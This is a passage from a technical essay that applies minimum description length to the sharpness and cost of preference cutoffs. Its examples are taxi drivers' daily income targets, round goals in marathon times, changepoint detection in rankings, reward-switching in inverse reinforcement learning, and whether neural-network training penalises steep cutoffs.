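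3. Repeat the count in another reasonable language and another unit. If the order of the hypotheses changes, the count alone doesn't decide between them.
4. Ask whether the claim holds for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts only such predictions from a theory based on a universal prior. "The penalty grows roughly like the logarithm of a typical cutoff" passes this test, and "this cutoff adds 16 bits" does not.
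5. Check whether the number refers to one particular cutoff or to all possible cutoffs together.
6. Try moving the cutoff into the planner or the person's beliefs. If the total length barely changes, look for the assumption or the evidence that makes it a preference.

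## Cutoffs in human choices and in the models fitted to them

Economists have argued since the 1990s about whether New York taxi drivers stop work once they have earned a set amount, like the fictional worker who stops at 437 dollars. A driver usually leases a cab for a twelve-hour shift, keeps the fares and may go home at any time, so after every drop-off the driver decides whether to continue. Records of these decisions help to show whether people have cutoffs and how sharp they are. Marathon times are better evidence on whether people choose round numbers.

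### Daily income targets

The standard theory of labour supply predicts that drivers work longer on days when they earn more per hour. A driver with a fixed income target stops earlier on those days, having reached the target sooner. With a target T and an hourly wage W, the driver works T/W hours, so a wage 1% higher means about 1% fewer hours. Economists call this a wage elasticity of −1, whereas the standard theory predicts a positive elasticity.

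Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, estimated the elasticity from three samples of drivers and found it significantly negative in two. It averaged about −1 for inexperienced drivers. In a 1996 working paper, they had suggested that drivers set a "loose" daily target and quit once they reach it.

Camerer and colleagues calculated the wage by dividing the day's income by the hours worked, so a record that overstates the hours also understates the wage. Such errors can make the elasticity look negative. They tried to correct for this by using the wages of other drivers on the same day, but that doesn't remove features of the day that affect both wages and hours, as Thakral and Tô (2021) explain in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*.

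Farber (2005), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, instead looked at whether drivers stopped or continued after each trip, and whether those who had earned more were more likely to stop after the same number of hours. Thakral and Tô calculate from his results that 10% more income raised the probability of stopping after 8.5 hours by 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0% to 4.4%. The data are therefore consistent with either a modest effect or no effect.

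Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, then estimated the targets. He found that drivers may have them, but that a driver's target varies substantially from day to day and that most shifts end before the driver reaches it. A target that changes daily is hard to justify in a two-part code because the sender needs a new numeral each day. For the worker, that numeral takes ten bits and shortens the codeword for the day's stop by only 3.17. Directly identifying which of the day's 19 jobs was the last takes only 4.2 bits. The daily numerals would therefore make the whole message longer unless the receiver knew something that predicted the target.

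Electronic trip records from taxis made much larger data sets available. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, used every New York cab trip from 2009 to 2013. The elasticities were generally positive, and only rarely strongly negative. New drivers with low elasticities were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned to work more on good days. But some signs of targets remained. Thakral and Tô report that the version published in 2015 found negative elasticities for a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers.

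Farber's model of a target also shows why it might affect only some days. In this model, a dollar below the target is worth more to the driver than a dollar above it, and each additional hour is more unpleasant than the last. On a day with a very low wage, the driver gives up before reaching the target, and on a day with a very high wage, the driver goes past it. The driver stops exactly at the target only if the wage is between two limits, W* and W**, whose ratio is

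W**/W* = ((1 + α)/(1 − α))^(1/(1 + ν)).

Here α measures how much the value of a dollar drops at the target, and 1/ν is the elasticity without a target. If a dollar below the target is worth twice as much as one above it and ν is 1, the upper limit is √2 times the lower one, or about 41% higher. U1 describes such a driver correctly only when the wage is within these limits. A full description needs α and ν as well as the target.

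### A target that moves during the day

Thakral and Tô studied the more than 170 million trips that New York drivers made in 2013. They compared decisions about whether to stop after the same amount of work, allowing for differences between drivers, times, places and weather. After 8.5 hours, a driver has a 13.2% chance of stopping after a given trip. If the driver has earned $26 (10%) more by then, the chance is about 13.6%. It is about 14.6% if the extra money came in the eighth hour. Extra income from the first four hours has little or no effect.

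The fictional worker's probability of stopping jumps from 10% to 90% at 437 dollars, so real drivers' cutoffs, if they have any, are far less sharp. A single decision provides only about 0.0001 bits of evidence, on average, for distinguishing a probability of 13.2% from one of 13.6%. Offsetting a ten-bit numeral would take about 100,000 such decisions, which helps explain why small samples couldn't settle the dispute.

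A fixed target can't explain why recent income matters more, because a dollar brings the driver equally close to the target whenever it arrives. This counts against the suggestions that Camerer and colleagues made informally, such as a round 250 dollars or twice the fee for leasing the cab. Both would have had short descriptions. Thakral and Tô propose a target that starts at the income the driver expects for the day and adjusts after each trip:

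new target = θ × old target + (1 − θ) × income now expected.

The target stays fixed all day if θ is 1 and adjusts fully and immediately to every surprise if θ is 0, in which case it no longer affects when the driver stops. Thakral and Tô estimate θ at 0.84, so the target adjusts by about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four hours. For example, if a driver with a target of $437 unexpectedly earns an extra $50, the target is about $457 an hour later and $482 after four hours. The surprise initially brings the driver $50 closer to the target, but after four hours only $5 of that remains.

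Comparing the models' fits shows whether the additional parameters save more bits in describing the decisions than they add to the model. Thakral and Tô report average log likelihoods for samples of 150,000 decisions, and dividing the differences between models by ln 2 converts them to bits.

| Model | Log likelihood | Bits saved compared with no target |
|---|---|---|
| No target | −27,295 | 0 |
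| Fixed target at the driver's average income | −27,242 | 76 |
| Target from the driver's average for that weekday | −27,061 | 338 |
| The same, adjusting during the day | −26,859 | 629 |
| The same, with a target for hours as well | −26,674 | 896 |

Stating one more parameter takes about ½ log₂ 150,000, or 8.6 bits. The strength of the target's effect and the speed of its adjustment are each a single parameter for all drivers, so both easily save more bits than they take to state. But the receiver has to know each driver's income on other shifts, from which the model calculates the target. If the sender instead had to state a fixed target for each driver, using ten bits, it would take about 900 shifts to save that many bits, at a saving of 76 bits per 150,000 decisions and 22 trips per shift. The drivers in these data worked about 157 shifts each in 2013, so this would take nearly six years.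 A coarser target would take fewer bits to state and so need fewer shifts.

Fatigue alone doesn't seem to explain why drivers stop after a profitable hour. If it did, the effect of recent income would become much stronger late in the shift, but it doesn't. The effect also persists when Thakral and Tô use only the differences in income that come from the speed of nearby traffic. Drivers don't seem to be leaving because business is about to get worse either, since high recent income predicts better earnings in the next hours. The target for hours is harder to interpret, because a driver may have an appointment at the end of the usual working day.

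Evidence for targets also comes from other countries. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* treats cancelled bookings and missing passengers in Singapore as unexpected changes in income, and finds that drivers respond as the target theory predicts. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, many of whom treat the cash they need that day as their target. An observer who knows each day's need can describe all the cutoffs with one short rule, while someone who sees only the drivers' earnings might infer a new arbitrary cutoff every day. Dupas and Robinson suspect that the rule helps drivers keep going in a physically demanding job. If so, the cutoff may be a way for drivers to motivate themselves rather than part of what they want.

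### Round goals in marathons

Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined 9,524,071 marathon finishing times (the published version uses slightly more). They found 51.4% more finishers in the last minute before three hours than in the first minute after it. The difference was 21.7% at 3:30 and 29.6% at four hours, but only 7% to 12% at 3:10, 3:20, 3:40 and 3:50. All these times are faster than the median, so without a round-number effect we would expect slightly more runners in the later minute.

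Few runners gain anything tangible from finishing just under a round number. Some round times qualify a runner for the Boston Marathon, but three hours has not been one of them since 1989. Official pacemakers can't be the main reason finishing times bunch there, because the times also bunch in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no pacemakers.

Allen and colleagues cite a survey that can be used to estimate how much shorter the code for a round goal should be. Of the runners who had a time goal, 27.8% named a multiple of 60 minutes, 49.4% a multiple of 30 and 70.5% a multiple of 10. Suppose all goals are whole minutes from 2:30 to 6:29, which gives 240 possibilities, and goals within each group are equally likely.

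| Goal | Share of goals | Possible goals | Bits for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hour, such as 4:00 | 27.8% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Half hour, such as 3:30 | 21.6% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Other multiple of ten minutes | 21.1% | 16 | 6.2 |
| Any other minute, such as 3:47 | 29.5% | 216 | 9.5 |

A uniform code takes 7.9 bits for every goal. The code that favors round times takes 6.1 bits on average, and assigns a full hour about fifty times the probability of an arbitrary minute. Runners therefore have a fairly strong preference for round numbers, although more than a quarter of their goals would still have the longest codewords. An observer shouldn't use the same code for daily incomes, because the taxi data don't support fixed round targets.

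The cutoff in finishing times is less sharp. The excess extends over several minutes because runners can't control their time exactly and some aim to finish a little early. Allen and colleagues estimate that the four-hour goal added 47,363 finishers to the four minutes before 4:00. Many runners with that goal finish well after four hours, since only about a quarter of the surveyed runners beat their own goals.

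Bunching also doesn't reveal the exact shape of the preference. The runner's satisfaction could jump at the goal, like the worker's change of preference at 437 dollars. Or each minute gained could be worth less once the runner has beaten the goal, which changes the slope without a jump. Allen and colleagues show that either one, combined with a gradual decline in how much further minutes matter, can produce the observed pattern. The size of the jump, the change in slope and the rate of decline would each need a parameter, and these parameters can take more bits than the goal itself.

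Runners respond to the goal until the end of the race. Those on pace at 40 kilometres to finish between 3:55 and 4:02 slow down by 6% to 8% over the remaining distance, while runners a few minutes faster or slower slow down by 8% to 11%. Some also change their goal along the way. Among runners who were on pace at halfway to beat a round time by at least 15 minutes but then slowed down, finishing times still bunch just before that round time. Such a runner may aim for 3:30 and later for 4:00, but a single rule, such as "aim for the next half hour still within reach", can describe both cutoffs.

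### A full MDL criterion for changing preferences

Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, use MDL to decide how often a whole set of rankings changes. The data are T comparisons in order of time, each between two of n items. When the data are someone's choices, the item that person picks wins the comparison. The underlying Bradley–Terry–Luce model gives each item a score θ and sets

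P(i beats j) = e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj).

Equal scores give each item a probability of 1/2, and a lead of 2.2 gives the better item a probability of 0.9. Han and Lee let the scores depend partly on d known features of the items, such as the genre and length of a film. All the scores can change at K unknown changepoints, which divide the comparisons into K + 1 segments of n₁, n₂ and so on. The total code length is

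log(K + 1) + (K + 1) log T + ½(n + d − 1)(log n₁ + … + log n_(K+1)) + misfit.

The first term is for the number of changepoints and includes an added 1 that Ng and colleagues' formula lacks. The second term is for their locations, each of which takes log T bits. It contains one log T too many, but this excess is the same for every K, so it doesn't affect which K is chosen. The third term follows the usual rule of half a logarithm per parameter. The misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed results.

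Two details of the formula are questionable. Han and Lee say they switch from base-2 to natural logarithms, but leave the misfit in bits. Taken literally, this makes the penalties 31% too small. They also count n + d − 1 parameters per segment, although the constraints that make their scores unique leave only n − 1 of them free.

The table uses their parameter count to show how many bits three changepoints add compared with none. The settings come from Han and Lee's simulations, with five features and four segments of equal length.

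| Items | Comparisons | Bits for the number of changepoints | Bits for their places | Bits for the new scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,800 | 2 | 34 | 184 |
| 20 | 4,400 | 2 | 36 | 340 |
| 50 | 8,000 | 2 | 39 | 834 |

With 50 items, the places account for less than 5% of the added bits. Most of the penalty is for the new preferences, as with the unrelated second ranking of twenty activities.

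The criterion can miss smaller changes because it replaces every score at every changepoint. Han and Lee mention a star player's injury as an example of a sudden shift in basketball. If the injury affects only one of 24 teams, naming that team takes 4.6 bits and stating its new score takes about 5 more after 1,000 games. The criterion instead adds well over a hundred bits for a complete set of new scores. A code that allowed partial changes could detect the injury from much less evidence.

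Larger changes were easy to find in the simulations. In every setting, the criterion found the right number of changepoints in at least 96 of 100 runs. An earlier method called DPLR was right in 69% to 93% of runs without item features and 60% to 95% with them, though it was at a disadvantage in the latter because it can't use the features. The average estimated locations were within a few comparisons of the true ones, except in one setting where the stated segment length doesn't match the reported results. Since the data always contained three changepoints, these simulations don't show how often the criterion would find a change where there is none.

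Han and Lee also analysed the results of 24 NBA teams from the 1980–81 to the 2015–16 season. With three features (salaries, three-point shooting and rebounds), the criterion adds 13 log n_k for the scores in each segment, compared with log T for each changepoint, where n_k is the number of games in the segment. It still selected nine changepoints. Han and Lee link them to events such as Michael Jordan's first retirement and the Dallas Mavericks' victory over the Miami Heat in 2011. These links are weak evidence, because almost every season has some event that could explain a change. The fit was about 10% better than DPLR's, but this figure doesn't count the bits for the parameters.

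### Reward functions that switch

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually assuming that the reward stays the same. Allowing the reward to change over time makes the problem harder, because many sequences of rewards then explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses the explanation with the fewest switches, without requiring the user to set the number of switches in advance. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding this explanation and provides guarantees for cases where the observer has estimated the policy from limited data.

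Minimising the number of switches differs from minimising bits because it counts a switch at an arbitrary time the same as one at a round time, counts every change in a weekly pattern separately, and leaves out the length of each reward function. It is closest to MDL when the switches are unrelated and the possible reward functions have about the same length.

Other models assume that an animal or person switches among a small set of reward functions, called intentions. Earlier work let the importance of several goals drift smoothly over time. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses sudden switches instead. In its model, the probability of switching depends only on the current intention, not on how long it has lasted.

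*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) points out that such a model can't represent fatigue or satiation, which build up over time. This limitation can increase the number of bits needed to encode the worker's choices. On a day of 23-dollar jobs, the worker decides 18 times to go on and once to stop. A model with a constant probability of stopping needs at least 5.7 bits to encode these choices, which it achieves when that probability is 1/19. U1 needs 2.9 bits, even with its allowance for errors. The cutoff therefore saves about 2.8 bits a day, and by the fourth day the total saving exceeds the ten bits needed to write its numeral.

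The 2026 model contains a network that summarises the history so far and estimates the current intention from that summary. The paper reports a test in a simulated grid world, where a hidden frustration counter affects the switches, much as accumulated earnings do for the worker. The model captured these switches, which depend on earlier history as well as the current intention. It can therefore learn something like a cutoff without an explicit numeral, though the network has many parameters.

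An MDL criterion would usually penalise a third intention much more than a third switch between the first two, because only the new intention needs its own reward function. Fitting time in Zhu and colleagues' model also grows with the square of the number of intentions.

### Whether trained networks penalise a cutoff by the bit

A neural network doesn't represent a cutoff as a written number, but its training could still favour functions with short descriptions. If training resembled the random draw that Carlsmith considers, the length of a function f in bits would be −log₂ P(f), where P(f) is the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce f.

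Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, discuss work suggesting that random parameters tend to produce simple functions. They expect this tendency to help with structured data and probably to hurt with more random data. The same group later stated the idea in the title of a 2023 paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. But this general tendency doesn't show that one cutoff carries a ten-bit penalty, because the size of the penalty depends on how P(f) varies among very similar functions.

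Another approach is to make training minimise description length directly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that suitable objectives exist for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Minimising one of them compresses any data set as well as possible, up to an additive constant, as the available resources grow. According to the paper, these objectives may be hard to optimise. Even perfect optimisation wouldn't guarantee a ten-bit penalty for a cutoff, because the constant could be more than ten bits.

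In ordinary training, a network can represent the worker's cutoff with a single unit whose output is

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w(x − c))),

where x is the day's earnings. The output rises from near 0 to near 1 around c, and the weight w controls how steeply. For an output of 0.01 at 436 dollars and 0.99 at 437, c has to be 436.5 and w has to be 9.2. If the same rise takes place over 100 dollars, w only has to be 0.092. Training often includes a penalty proportional to the square of each weight, and this penalty is 10,000 times as large for the sharp cutoff.

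A steep unit also takes longer to learn. Suppose c is already correct and the network trains on choices m dollars above and below it. Each step of plain gradient descent then changes w in proportion to m, while the weight needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/m. The number of steps therefore grows like 1/m². Learning from choices half a dollar from the cutoff takes 10,000 times as many steps as from choices 50 dollars away. Training methods that adapt their step size can reduce this difference.

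Neither effect depends on the number of digits in the cutoff. A cutoff at 500 dollars needs the same w as one at 437, so this network is not biased toward round numbers. The ten bits can reappear if training resembles a random draw, because a value of c drawn uniformly from the range falls within the right dollar about once in 1,024 draws, whether the cutoff is 437 or 500. A language model that reads the earnings as text represents numbers differently and might handle some of them more easily than others.

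These calculations describe one unit. They don't measure the penalty on a cutoff in a learned reward model, and neither do Mingard and colleagues or *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. An experiment could train such models on the choices of simulated workers, some with a sharp cutoff at 437 or 500 dollars and others with a gradual change around the same amounts. If the models learned the 500-dollar cutoff from fewer choices than the 437-dollar one, that would suggest a penalty on digits. If they learned both cutoffs equally fast but the gradual changes faster, that would suggest a penalty on steepness.
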